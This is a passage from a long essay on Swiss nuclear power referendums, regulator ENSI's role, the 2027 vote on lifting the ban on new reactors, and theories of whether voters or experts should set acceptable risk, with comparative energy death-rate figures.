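| Earthquakes | Little seismic activity and no sign of active faults nearby | Monitor small tremors and study the local ground at all three sites; study rockfalls and landslides at Mühleberg |
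| Floods | Raising the ground can protect Mühleberg and Niederamt | Show how a once-in-10,000-years flood would affect all of Beznau, including the existing reactors |
| Aircraft crashes | A suitable design can control the danger | Prove this for the construction permit |
| Radiation | Plans sufficient for this stage | Keep the dose to any neighbour below 0.3 millisieverts a year from the whole site |
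| Waste | Companies have shown that disposal is possible | None; the repository plans include space for waste from new plants |

KNS agreed that the reports met the legal requirements. But because so many people live near the sites, it also recommended designing the plants so that even an accident with severe core damage would very probably not require drastic emergency measures outside the sites.

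In its press release *Mit inländischen Kernkraftwerken gegen die Stromlücke* (2010), the business federation economiesuisse took the reports as proof that the applications were of first-class quality. The Green Party in Lucerne (Grüne Luzern) complained that the applications contained almost nothing about the safety systems of the reactors that might be built. In its submission, it argued that nobody could judge whether people would be safe without knowing how a particular reactor would behave at a particular site.

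Both had a point. ENSI had done what the law required at this stage, mainly assessing the sites. But the chance of a core melt depends heavily on the design, so voters would have had no estimate of that chance for the plant they were voting on. The vote comes before the detailed design because the design is expensive, and companies do not want to pay for it until they know whether the public will accept a plant.

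In February 2011, 51.2% of voters in the canton of Bern supported the Mühleberg replacement in a consultative referendum. Four weeks later the Fukushima accident began, and on 14 March the energy minister, Doris Leuthard, suspended all three licensing procedures. ENSI and KNS had reported, but the Federal Council had not yet decided, so no licence ever reached parliament or the national electorate. In May the government decided not to replace the existing reactors, and parliament agreed later that year. ENSI had not withdrawn its findings on the sites, but politicians had changed their minds about how much danger to accept, or about how much voters would accept.

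### How long may an old reactor run?

Switzerland still had five reactors, and their age mattered more once it had decided not to replace them. Their licences have no end date, so they can run for as long as they are safe. ENSI can order unsafe reactors to shut down. ENSI's *Swiss federal authorities* explains that the owner can otherwise choose the closing date for commercial reasons. Axpo, which owns Beznau, plans to run the plant's first reactor until 2033, when it will be 64 years old.

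The courts ruled on how far the government could rely on the nuclear regulator, ENSI. In 2012 the Federal Administrative Court restored a time limit on Mühleberg's licence. It held that the energy department should have examined the question itself instead of leaving so much to ENSI. The Federal Supreme Court overturned this ruling in March 2013, according to a government report on admin.ch. Mühleberg's owner, BKW, could then run the plant without a time limit, but closed it in 2019 because the necessary investment was no longer worthwhile.

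Parliament meanwhile considered two stricter rules for old reactors. One would have required owners to apply for each further ten years of operation after the first 40. The *MoratoriumPlus* initiative of 2003 had proposed similar intervals. The other, known as "rising safety", would have made owners keep improving a plant for as long as it ran. Owners have little commercial reason to spend money on a reactor they are about to close. AefU (2014), a letter from an environmental doctors' group and a church organisation, urged members of parliament to adopt both rules and said that ENSI supported them.

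In December 2014 the National Council accepted the ten-year applications but rejected "rising safety", according to the campaign group Allianz Atomausstieg (2014). In autumn 2015 the Council of States, the upper house, rejected the applications by 25 votes to 20. Nuklearforum Schweiz (2015), an association that promotes nuclear power, reported that the majority thought existing law was sufficient. In February 2016 the National Council's energy committee gave up the applications, along with any fixed limit on a reactor's life.

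Existing law gave ENSI considerable power, including through regular safety reviews. The disagreement was largely about who should bear the burden of proof. The rejected rule would have shut down an old reactor unless its owner won an extension, whereas existing law lets it keep running unless ENSI finds a reason to stop it.

### Beznau 1 stands still for three years

Beznau 1 gave ENSI such a reason while parliament was still debating. The reactor, which started up in 1969, shut down for maintenance in March 2015. That summer, ultrasonic tests found more than 900 small irregularities in the steel of the pressure vessel, which holds the fuel and the cooling water.

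A reactor can have backup pumps, but it has only one pressure vessel. Radiation from the fuel slowly makes the vessel's steel brittle. If cold emergency water hit hot, brittle steel, a flaw could grow into a crack. ENSI therefore wanted to know what the irregularities were and whether the vessel could withstand such a shock.

Axpo had a copy of part of the vessel made by the original method, so that its engineers could cut up the copy and examine similar irregularities. They concluded that the irregularities were bits of aluminium oxide that had been in the steel since the vessel was made. ENSI consulted a panel of international experts, accepted the explanation in March 2018 and allowed the reactor to restart.

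Beznau 1 was therefore offline during both of the next two nuclear referendums. Opponents could point to the hundreds of unexplained flaws in its vessel, while defenders could point to the regulator's refusal to let it run until someone explained them. The 2016 initiative proposed closing the plants when they reached a set age, but neither the flaws nor the brittleness depended on a reactor reaching a particular age.

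### Fixed closing dates, November 2016

The Greens' initiative, launched soon after Fukushima, would have banned nuclear power and limited each reactor's life to 45 years. UVEK (2016), the energy department's case against it, gives the closing dates as 2017 for Mühleberg and both Beznau reactors, 2024 for Gösgen and 2029 for Leibstadt. Parliament had dropped the ten-year applications months earlier, so voters had to choose between these dates and licences without an end date.

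On 27 November 2016, voters rejected the initiative by 1,300,860 to 1,099,409, with 45.8% in favour, according to the official count certified in Bundesrat (2017). It lost the cantonal vote by 18 to 5. In polls for the public broadcaster, support had been 57% in October and 48% in mid-November.

Lutz and Lebert's *VOTO-Studie zur eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 27. November 2016* (2017) surveyed 1,578 citizens in the three weeks after the vote. Of those who had voted, 76% wanted a Switzerland without nuclear power, as did 63% of no voters. About a third of all voters (0.63 × 54.2% ≈ 34%) thus wanted to give up nuclear power but voted against the initiative.

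The timetable was the main reason people voted no. In an open-ended question, 70% of no voters mentioned that the exit was too early, for example because it was rushed or alternatives were not ready. When presented with the argument that the timetable was unrealistic, 82% of no voters agreed, compared with 26% of yes voters. Most yes voters (85%) believed that a fast exit would make the country safer, but only 25% of no voters did.

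The opponents had also campaigned on timing. Their leaflet, ausstiegsinitiative-nein.ch's *Nein zu Kurzschlusshandlungen beim Atomausstieg* (2016), warned of a "chaotic" immediate shutdown, less secure supplies, more coal power and costs in the billions. When people who voted no gave their reasons, 42% mentioned the electricity supply, but few mentioned coal or costs. On voting day Leibstadt was also out of service because of problems with its fuel, so about half of the country's nuclear capacity was idle. The initiative's supporters could say that the country still had electricity, though winter was only beginning.

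The campaign may have changed some people's minds. In the survey, 63% of voters said they had decided from the start, 30% during the campaign and 7% at the last moment. If three in ten of the 37% who decided late had first leaned towards yes and then voted no, that would be enough to explain the 11-point fall in support since October. Such a shift fits the polls but doesn't prove that the leaflet persuaded anyone. People interviewed after a vote may repeat the winning side's slogan as their own reason, and a closing date only months away may have worried voters even without the campaign. Swedes had likewise favoured an eventual phase-out while opposing the closure of a particular reactor.

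Votes also varied with trust in electricity companies and environmental groups. Among people who highly trusted the electricity companies, 17% voted yes, compared with 66% of those who highly trusted environmental groups. People with high trust in the Federal Council, which had advised a no vote, were only slightly more likely than others to vote yes. The public also understood the question much better than in 1979, with 88% of voters in 2016 saying it was easy to understand.

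### A ban on new plants, May 2017

Six months later, voters decided on the government's own plan, a new Energy Act that promoted renewable energy and saving electricity, and barred the government from granting framework licences for new reactors. It set no closing dates for existing reactors. The Swiss People's Party, the largest right-wing party, forced an optional referendum. On 21 May 2017, 58.2% of voters accepted the act, and the ban took effect on 1 January 2018.

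As in 1990, the Swiss had voted to stop building reactors but not to close existing ones early. Support for a phase-out was almost the same (47.1% in 1990, 45.8% in 2016), and support for stopping construction rose slightly, from 54.5% in 1990 to 58.2% in 2017. But in 1990 they voted on the construction halt separately, whereas the 2017 act combined the ban with subsidies for solar and wind power. Voters who wanted the subsidies but not the ban had to accept or reject both.

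Before the 2017 vote, ENSI had made no finding that new reactors would be unsafe. Its most recent published view of the proposed sites was the favourable one from 2010, and nobody had submitted a design for it to review.

### "Stop the Blackout"

In February 2024, opponents of the ban submitted a popular initiative called "Electricity for everyone at all times (Stop the Blackout)". It would write a secure electricity supply into the constitution, make the federal government assign responsibility for it, and permit every climate-friendly way of generating electricity, including nuclear power. The members of the committee behind it came from the People's Party, the centre-right Liberals and business.

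The Federal Council opposed the initiative because it would disturb the division of responsibility for energy between the federal government, the cantons and the municipalities. But it agreed with lifting the ban, and noted that changing the law would be enough to do so. In August 2024 it decided to offer an indirect counter-proposal, an ordinary law that parliament can adopt as an alternative to changing the constitution. The law would remove the bans on licensing new plants and changes to existing ones, according to World Nuclear News' *Legislative changes proposed to remove Swiss new reactor ban*.

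Most cantons opposed the plan in the consultation that followed. According to documents on Demokratis, a consultation website, eight supported it, including Aargau and Zurich. Most of the eight did so on condition that the government first clarify who would pay for new plants and how to protect renewable energy. The cantons' opposition made the form of the proposal important, because the initiative would have gone to a vote automatically and needed a majority of both voters and cantons, while the law needed a vote only if opponents collected enough signatures, and then only a majority of voters. Fokus Anti-Atom (2025), a campaign group, called it undemocratic to carry out the initiative's aims in a way that avoided a popular vote.

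The Council of States approved the law in March 2026 by 26 to 12. Spörri's *Röstis AKW-Plan gestoppt* reports that on 15 June, after ten hours of debate, the National Council voted 100 to 97 to send the bill back to the government to work out the financing first. The Council of States refused to wait. Its energy committee had already requested a report on the costs by the end of the year, in time for any popular vote, according to Bluewin's *Ständerat stellt sich gegen Rösti-Bremse* (2026). On 18 June the National Council gave way and approved the law.

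A proposal in parliament would have sent the bill back on the grounds that the repository planned at Nördlich Lägern, near Zurich, had room only for waste from the existing plants. The text, published by the Schweizer Parlament, also called for expert reports with ENSI's involvement. In 2010, ENSI had found that the repository plans allowed for waste from new reactors. The bill went ahead, and parliament lifted the ban without settling whether the country would need another repository.

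Opponents handed in 131,793 signatures on 6 October, more than two and a half times the number required. On 28 October the Federal Council set the vote for 28 February 2027, with four other proposals on the ballot, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation*.

The "Stop the Blackout" initiative is not among them, and its committee says it is happy with the law. Swiss rules let a committee withdraw an initiative on condition that the counter-proposal takes effect, so if voters reject the law in February, the initiative itself could still go to a vote.

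### What the two sides argue about

Supporters of the law talk mostly about supply. They call for "openness to technology", meaning that the state should not rule out any low-emission way of producing electricity. Albert Rösti, the energy minister, told parliament that nuclear plants provided 30% of the country's electricity and that renewable energy was growing more slowly than planned. The Liberals warn of a shortage in winter, when the country already has to import up to 12% of its electricity, according to the financial news site cash. *Facts beat polemics* (2026), by economiesuisse, adds that without nuclear power Switzerland might need gas-fired plants and import too much electricity.

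An alliance of business groups and electricity companies campaigning to lift the ban says that doing so is not a decision to build, and that the licensing procedures would deal with safety, financing and location, according to World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026). This is legally correct. Voters who would accept a reactor that ENSI approved can vote yes now and wait for the details, but waiting doesn't help those who think even a fully licensed reactor is too risky.

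The Liberals also promise the people the last word on any concrete project "at any time", which overstates voters' power. Citizens could demand a vote on the framework licence, but not on the construction permit or the operating licence.

The opponents, an alliance of the Social Democrats, Greens, Green Liberals, parts of the Centre Party and environmental groups, call new plants "dangerous, expensive and unnecessary". Bündnis «Nein zu neuen AKW»'s *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (2026) devotes only one of its four sections of argument to accidents and waste. There the alliance says that for years to come Switzerland could build only conventional reactors, whose fuel melts if the cooling fails, and that Fukushima showed this can happen in a country with the highest safety standards. The other three sections cover who would pay, how long construction would take, where the uranium would come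 from, and what voters have already decided.

The alliance cites BKW's head of production, who said that new plants were "not realistic" under present conditions and would cost towards the upper end of estimates of 10 to 40 billion francs. Yet BKW belongs to the alliance campaigning for a yes. A company can want to keep an option it does not expect to use, but BKW's position makes the law look less urgent. Rösti gave parliament a range of 4 to 13 billion francs when discussing the financing, according to Blick's *Rückweisung! Nationalrat erteilt AKW-Rösti eine Abfuhr*. The two ranges may not measure the same thing, which is a good reason to want the promised report before voting.

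Of the three laws that voters approved, only the 2017 act banned new reactors. The 2023 and 2024 laws promoted climate protection and renewable electricity, and people could support both laws and also want nuclear power. This weakens the opponents' claim that voters have already chosen renewable energy three times.

A news agency summary published in October by the news outlet cash included arguments about winter supply, climate, cost, construction time and investment, but none about accidents. In 2016, 58% of yes voters named safety or a general opposition to nuclear power among their reasons. They may still care as much about safety in 2027, but the published arguments are more about cost than danger.

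### An even split in the polls

The research institute gfs.bern polled 1,015 citizens on the counter-proposal between 23 March and 15 April 2026, before parliament's final vote on it. According to SRF's *Atomkraft* (2026), 50% were in favour and 44% against. With a sample of that size, the lead could be anywhere from zero to about 12 points. The association of electricity companies, which is now campaigning for a yes vote, commissioned the poll. An online poll in September 2024 found 53% in favour of lifting the ban.

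In the same survey by gfs.bern, 59% thought it sensible to build "new generation" nuclear plants, nine points more than supported the law. Some of them may have been thinking of reactors that cannot melt down, which nobody can yet sell to Switzerland. And 79% wanted to keep the existing plants running as long as they were safe, which is the policy voters preferred in 2016 when they rejected fixed closing dates.

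Support for the 2016 initiative collapsed during the campaign, so these numbers should not be read as a forecast. That campaign hurt the side that wanted to change the law, and in February that side will be the supporters of nuclear power. But their ballot is easier to explain than the one in 1979, because a yes vote is for allowing new reactors and a no vote is for keeping the ban.

### What would have to follow a yes

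Jochen Markard, co-author of a scientific report on the future of Swiss nuclear power, lists seven hurdles in *What factors influence the construction of new nuclear power plants in Switzerland*, an interview for the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT). The table also includes ENSI's role in the later stages.

| Hurdle | Who decides | National vote |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting the ban | Voters | 28 February 2027 |
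| Electricity agreement with the European Union | Parliament | Possible |
| Law to subsidise a new plant | Parliament | Possible |
| Decision to invest | Electricity companies and investors | No |
| Framework licence | Federal Council and parliament, after ENSI's review of the site | Possible |
| Construction permit | Energy department, after ENSI's review of the design | No, but people can object |
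| Construction and start of operation | Owner, with an operating licence after a further review by ENSI | No |

The European agreement is on the list because a large reactor can stop without warning, and Switzerland then has to import the missing electricity. The Gösgen reactor was out of service for ten months until March 2026. Without secure access to the European grid, Switzerland might have to build reserve power stations as well.

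Markard does not expect a new reactor to run before 2050, even if every step succeeds without delay. Beznau is due to close by 2033, and Leibstadt, the youngest plant, will turn 60 in 2044. A yes vote in February therefore cannot close a winter electricity gap in the 2030s. In that decade, the country will depend on imports, renewable energy and ENSI's judgment of how long the old reactors can safely run.

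After February, voters could have up to three more chances to stop a new plant, the last at the framework licence stage. By then, as in 2010, they would have ENSI's opinion of the site, but ENSI would not yet have reviewed the detailed design.

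## Should voters or experts set the acceptable risk?

If a framework licence goes to a vote in Switzerland, voters will already have ENSI's report on the site, but they can refuse the licence for any reason, including ones ENSI has no power to consider. Few other countries have followed expert review with a popular vote in this way. Philosophers, psychologists and political scientists have argued since the 1970s over who should decide how much risk is acceptable, and nearly fifty years of nuclear votes provide some evidence on their claims.

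### Consent to an imposed danger

In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), the American philosopher of science Kristin Shrader-Frechette argues that people exposed to a dangerous technology have a claim to refuse it, much as a patient may refuse an operation that every surgeon recommends. Unlike a mountaineer, who chooses the danger and enjoys the climb, someone living near a new reactor may not have chosen the reactor or its danger, and much of the benefit goes to people far away. Shrader-Frechette concludes that an imposed risk needs a stronger justification than a chosen one of the same size, and that when nobody knows the probabilities well, those who want to impose the risk bear the burden of proof.

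A referendum provides only part of this consent. The patient decides for herself, but a voter on the losing side has to live with the majority's choice. In Sweden's 1980 referendum, 38.7% of voters wanted a fast closure, but the country went on to add six more reactors. Giving everyone at risk a veto would make it impossible to build a reactor, a dam or a chemical works. A vote gives collective permission, and its moral weight depends on who can take part. In Switzerland, the people of Basel opposed the reactor planned nearby, while many communities with existing plants supported nuclear power, and a national vote can override either. People in neighbouring countries and the generations that will inherit the waste have no vote.

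Refusing a reactor can also expose people to a danger they never agreed to. Nobody asked the Austrians downwind of the Dürnrohr coal plant for their consent. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his co-authors pointed out in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that no level of risk is acceptable or unacceptable by itself, because people choose between options that each have their own dangers, costs and benefits. A one in 1,000 chance of disaster may be worth taking if the alternatives are worse, but not if a safer option costs the same.

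This is also why they regard the acceptable level of risk as a value judgment. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail, but their training doesn't equip them to decide how much cheap electricity is worth a given chance of making a valley uninhabitable. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to avoid the problem by looking at the dangers people already tolerated. He estimated that they accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. But people may tolerate a danger because they don't know about it or can't escape it.

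In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The participants generally considered existing risks too high, contrary to Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance, but they were willing to accept more risk from activities they thought more beneficial. The group was too small and unusual to represent Americans as a whole, but the study does show that people without technical training can make the kind of trade-off between risk and benefit that setting an acceptable risk requires.

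Dorothy Nelkin and Michael Pollak compared the nuclear debates in Sweden, the Netherlands and Austria in the late 1970s, and thought that governments often misunderstood what people were objecting to. Officials assumed that opponents lacked information and offered it to them, but many opponents wanted a share in the decision. Austria's information campaign is a good example, since it turned scattered local groups into a national movement.

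### Reasons and commitments

One argument for experts is that their commitments are more credible than those of politicians. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, the political scientist Majone (1998) suggests that parliaments give power to independent agencies more for this reason than for their expertise, since politicians already write extremely detailed tax laws and can hire consultants when they need them. But a government holds power only until the next election, and no parliament can bind its successor, so both have little incentive to pursue policies whose benefits come decades later. An agency one step removed from elections can be more consistent.

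His argument applies especially to electricity. A company that has built a power station can't use it for anything else, so a later government can destroy much of its value and face few political consequences. Companies that expect this won't build. Austrian utilities lost almost everything they had spent on Zwentendorf, and Swedish officials now want to promise compensation to the owners of new reactors because investors remember the phase-out.

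Majone's second argument is that an agency has to explain its decisions. From the 1960s, American judges increasingly required regulators to support new rules with a written record and findings that a court could examine. When ENSI judged three Swiss sites suitable in 2010, it listed its conditions, and critics could dispute them one by one. Voters don't have to give reasons, and a ballot doesn't record any. After the Swiss vote of February 1979, researchers had to interview voters to discover that some had mistakenly voted for the side they opposed.

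These advantages depend on an independent and accountable agency, and during many of the votes no such agency existed. Italy's safety authority was not independent in 1987, and Switzerland's became independent only in 2009. Majone himself wrote in 1998 that European regulators were generally less independent and less accountable than American ones. British law even encouraged agencies not to give reasons for their decisions, because a court could then find nothing to review. The case for delegation is therefore stronger today than when most of these countries first voted.

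Majone also concedes that elected politicians can transfer their powers to an agency but not their legitimacy, and that this may be the greatest drawback of delegation. He quotes Marver Bernstein, an American critic of the 1950s, who feared "the substitution of the voice of the expert for the voice of the people". Voigt reports in *Non-Majoritarian Institutions* that some political scientists now go further and argue that independent expert bodies strengthen populists and contribute to democratic backsliding. Majone would keep agencies independent but make them more accountable through clear legal objectives, public hearings and review by courts.

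However, nuclear law has often lacked clear objectives. Parliaments have required "adequate protection", "complete safety" or "no safety concerns" and left officials to work out what the words mean. A regulator who decides how strong an earthquake a plant must withstand is then setting the acceptable risk, because no elected body has done so. Majone's argument supports letting the regulator apply a standard consistently much more than it supports letting the regulator choose the standard.

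### Dahl's test

In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile, the American political scientist Robert Dahl (1985) lists reactor safety and nuclear waste among the problems so technical that people might want to leave them to "guardians", Plato's name for rulers chosen for their superior knowledge and virtue. He concentrates on nuclear weapons, the hardest case for democracy he could find, because no subject seems more suitable for guardians. If guardians have no special claim to decide about nuclear weapons, they are unlikely to have one on other subjects.

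Guardians would need technical knowledge, moral understanding and the will to serve the public good. Dahl finds a moral judgment in every choice he examines in nuclear strategy, such as whether a country may threaten a war that it would be wrong to fight. Even whether a risk is acceptable depends on how good or bad each outcome would be, how likely it is, and whether one cares more about getting the best result or avoiding the worst. Strategists have no special training in judging how good or bad outcomes are, or in choosing between those two aims. Dahl suspects that their specialisation may even dull their moral sense.

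The case for leaving decisions to expert guardians is stronger for reactors than for nuclear weapons. Engineers have thousands of reactor-years of experience and can test pumps, valves and pressure vessels, whereas estimates of how a nuclear war would go are mostly guesses, because no two countries have ever fought one. More of the decision about reactors is technical, so experts should have a larger say in it. But Dahl's third element still applies, because two engineers who agree on the probability of a core melt can disagree about whether to guard against the worst case, which is not an engineering question.

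His argument shows that experts have no special authority over values, but it doesn't establish whether a mass vote is a good way to find out what people value.

### Is dread a mistake?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is one of the best-known critics of letting public fear set policy. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he describes probability neglect: when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how terrible it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. He relies partly on an experiment in which the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and only $10 for a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, the typical answer rose from $1 to $18 between the same two probabilities.

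If voters respond to a reactor as those people responded to the shock, regulators could cut the chance of a core melt from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 and barely change the vote.

Paul Slovic, one of Fischhoff's co-authors, has another explanation for why people fear reactors. He and his colleagues asked people to rate dangers on many characteristics and found that most of the ratings reflected two factors. One is dread, which combines lack of control, possible catastrophe, death, and an unfair division of danger and benefit. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for dangers that are new, invisible, slow to take effect or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored very high on both. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked it as the most dangerous of 30 activities and technologies, while a small group of risk experts ranked it twentieth and put motor vehicles first.

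The experts' ratings largely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year. The non-experts estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths of any activity in an ordinary year, but they rated it as riskier than the experts did because they feared what might happen in an extraordinary year.

That concern can be reasonable. A thousand accidents that each kill one person leave towns and families mostly intact, while one accident that empties a region does not. Someone may also reasonably object more to a danger that others impose on her than to one she chooses, or distrust an official estimate after Lewis and colleagues found that its error bars were far too narrow. These are judgments about what matters and whom to believe, and citing average deaths does not refute them. Other fears rest on factual errors, such as the belief that a power reactor can explode like an atomic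 bomb. A referendum gives votes based on either kind of fear equal weight, which is the best reason for Sunstein's caution.

Unfamiliarity also affects which catastrophes people worry about. The deadliest accident in the history of electricity was the collapse of China's Banqiao dam in 1975. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* uses an estimate of about 171,000 deaths. Three years later, Austrians rejected a nuclear reactor, though their country got most of its electricity from hydropower. Austrian dams may well be safer than Banqiao was, but defenders of Western reactors also say that those reactors are safer than Chernobyl was.

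### The deaths that nobody voted on

Our World in Data, a research website, compares sources of electricity by the number of deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour produced. One terawatt-hour is about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | about 25 |
| Oil | about 18 |
| Gas | about 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
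| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure assumes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, which critics would call far too low for Chernobyl. Some estimates of its eventual cancer deaths reach 60,000. Adding that many to the Fukushima deaths and dividing by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that nuclear plants generated between 1965 and 2021 gives

62,314 ÷ 96,876 ≈ 0.64 deaths per terawatt-hour.

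This is about twenty times the published figure and still well below the figure for gas. Nuclear accidents would have had to kill about 290,000 people for nuclear power to have been as deadly as gas, and about 2.4 million for it to have been as deadly as coal.

The fossil fuel figures are probably too low. Our World in Data's *Death rates per unit of electricity production* (2026) still takes them from a 2007 study of European power stations, which have better pollution controls than most. Our World in Data thinks the worldwide rate for coal could be four to nine times higher, based on newer research on air pollution.

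A plant the size of Zwentendorf, running 80% of the time, produces about 5 terawatt-hours a year. Generating that much electricity in average European coal plants would have caused about 125 early deaths a year. If the reactor had a one in 1,000 chance of a core melt each year, twenty times Rasmussen's estimate, and a melt would kill 10,000 people, melts would cause an average of ten deaths a year. Austria did not replace the whole output with coal, so the real difference was smaller. But where coal would replace a reactor, coal is better for health only under very pessimistic assumptions about the reactor.

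Germany is the best-studied real case. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) uses hourly power plant data to estimate what would have happened if Germany had not closed more than half of its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly through deaths from air pollution. Policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the likelihood or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

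An earlier version of the study, which received more attention, put the cost at $12.2 billion and the additional deaths at 1,100 a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The published range is lower, so the number of deaths is less certain than headlines suggested. A later preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimates that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions by keeping its plants. The result depends on what replaces the reactors. Closing a nuclear plant once there is enough wind and solar power to replace it would cause few deaths.

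The German Bundestag made this choice without a referendum, by 513 votes to 79, after the government had consulted a reactor safety commission and an ethics commission. An elected parliament with expert advice can evidently neglect air pollution as easily as voters can.

Voters do seem to have neglected the deaths that air pollution would cause if fossil fuels replaced nuclear power. They often considered what would replace the reactors, but they thought mainly about whether there would be enough electricity and what it would cost. Swiss opponents of fixed closing dates in 2016, for example, mentioned the electricity supply far more often than coal. When Austrians voted in 1978, neither voters nor experts could have estimated these deaths properly, because researchers established how many people fine particles kill only from the 1990s on. People voting in 2027 can use that research.

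### Evidence, accidents or parties?

None of the national votes between 1978 and 2026 overturned a completed finding that a particular plant was safe or unsafe. Austria voted before the last permit, Taiwan before the restart review and Kazakhstan before anybody had chosen a reactor. Swiss voters came closest in 2017, when they banned new plants even though ENSI had approved the sites seven years earlier. ENSI had never reviewed a design, however. In 1990, 2003 and 2016 the Swiss refused to close reactors that the regulator allowed to run, which was at least consistent with its view. Voters mostly decided whether they wanted nuclear power, needed the electricity or trusted the people in charge. This record gives little support to the fear that the public will overrule engineers on engineering. It also gives little reason to hope that voters will use the engineers' findings, partly because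 so few findings were ready in time.

Accidents had a clearer but brief effect. In Sweden, opposition to nuclear power rose by 5 to 10 percentage points after Three Mile Island and fell back within six months, according to Holmberg and Hedberg. Chernobyl shifted opinion by 10 to 20 points, and most of that shift disappeared within a year.

Voters should learn from a nuclear accident. Suppose that in early 1979 a voter thought the true rate of core melts was as likely to be one per 1,000 reactor-years as Rasmussen's one per 20,000. The chance of at least one melt in the first 300 reactor-years was about 26% at the higher rate and 1.5% at the lower one. After Three Mile Island, she should therefore consider the higher rate about 17 times more likely than the lower. She should still think so in September unless operators have fixed what went wrong. When opinion jumps and falls back within months,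 people seem to be reacting to the news more than learning from the accident, although some may have been reassured by the improvements regulators required after each accident.

Nuclear accidents did not decide every vote that followed them. A year after Three Mile Island, Sweden voted to start its reactors, and the Swiss accepted their revised nuclear law within two months of the accident. Italy voted heavily against nuclear power both 18 months after Chernobyl and three months after Fukushima. A rule against voting within a year of a major accident would have allowed the first Italian vote and postponed the second.

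Parties had the best-documented influence on public opinion. In December 1973, when Swedish parties had only begun to disagree, 43% of Swedes had no opinion on nuclear power, and 61% of the rest wanted more of it. Thirteen months later, after an intense public debate, 68% of those with an opinion were against. The Conservatives and Liberals kept quiet about their support for nuclear power during the 1976 election and voiced it afterwards. Within half a year, although reactors had not become safer, opposition fell from 58% to 31% among Conservative supporters and from 64% to 35% among Liberal supporters.

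Holmberg and Hedberg also measured how closely people's views on nuclear power matched their party, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure was 0.45 in 1976, peaked at 0.49 in 1980, the year of the referendum, and fell to 0.40 two years later. Opinion therefore followed party most closely during a referendum that the parties had presented as a way to take the question out of party politics. Party still mattered less than in Sweden's 1957 pensions referendum, when close to 90% of voters chose an option their party supported, compared with about 75% in 1980.

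Holmberg regards such influence as a legitimate part of democracy, and he is right about questions of value. A Social Democrat who trusts her party to weigh jobs against danger is delegating that judgment, much as parliament delegates to a regulator. But the party's position is not evidence of how safe reactors are.

Differences between countries also support this. In a 2008 European Union survey, more than 60% of people in Sweden, Lithuania and Bulgaria favoured nuclear power, compared with about one in seven Austrians. All four countries had access to the same international research on reactor accidents. Countries where nuclear power is popular are more likely to build reactors, but people may also get used to the reactors they have, so we can't tell from the survey which came first. But national history clearly matters. After Fukushima, a poll by Gallup International's network in 47 countries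 found that support had fallen from 57% to 49%, a much smaller difference than the one between Sweden and Austria.

### Who writes the question

The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how much the result of a vote can depend on who writes the question. Suppose a country has no reactors, and the voter in the middle of the range of opinion would like four. She dislikes having too many as much as having too few, so eight would be as bad to her as none, and she will accept any proposal for up to seven rather than have none. A government that wants as many as possible can offer "seven or none" and win, and the result will look like popular support for seven reactors even though most voters would have preferred four.

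Bundling several decisions into one question creates a similar problem. Suppose 100 people vote on a law that bans new reactors and subsidises solar power. Thirty-five want both parts, 30 want only the subsidies but care enough about them to accept the ban, and 35 want neither. The law passes by 65 to 35, although the ban alone would have lost by the same margin.

Most of the countries had some version of these problems. Sweden gave voters no option to keep nuclear power, and Italy could ask only about clauses of existing laws. Switzerland combined its ban with subsidies in 2017, while Austria's statute would have both approved the technology and granted a start-up permit. Bulgaria's parliamentary majority removed the plant's name from the question, and Kazakhstan's question did not name a supplier. Control of the date also mattered. In Taiwan, a proposal with 74% support failed in an August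 vote.

It helps to ask voters about construction and closure separately. In 1990 the Swiss could halt reactor construction without closing existing reactors, and they did. It also helps if opponents can put their own proposal on the ballot, as Swiss citizens can, because the government is then not the only one writing the questions. But citizens' committees also write one-sided questions. The Swiss phase-out initiative of 2016 set closing dates that many supporters of a phase-out considered too early.

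Experts also answer a question that someone else wrote. A regulator reviews a company's proposed design against the legal standard and has no power to choose wind farms instead. Agenda control therefore remains when the decision is left to the regulator, but more of it goes to parliament and the applicant.

### What votes did to regulators and policy

There is little sign that safety regulators became stricter because a vote was coming. The filtered vents in Sweden and Switzerland, the European stress tests and most other expensive improvements followed accidents. Sweden's safety committee reported before the 1980 referendum, but the government had appointed it because of the Three Mile Island accident.

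Governments were more responsive than regulators. The Swiss government responded to popular initiatives by offering stricter nuclear laws in the late 1970s and again around 2001. It went on to win the votes, but the prospect of losing gave it a reason to make concessions. These mostly concerned procedure and waste, and did not lower the maximum accident rate allowed for a plant.

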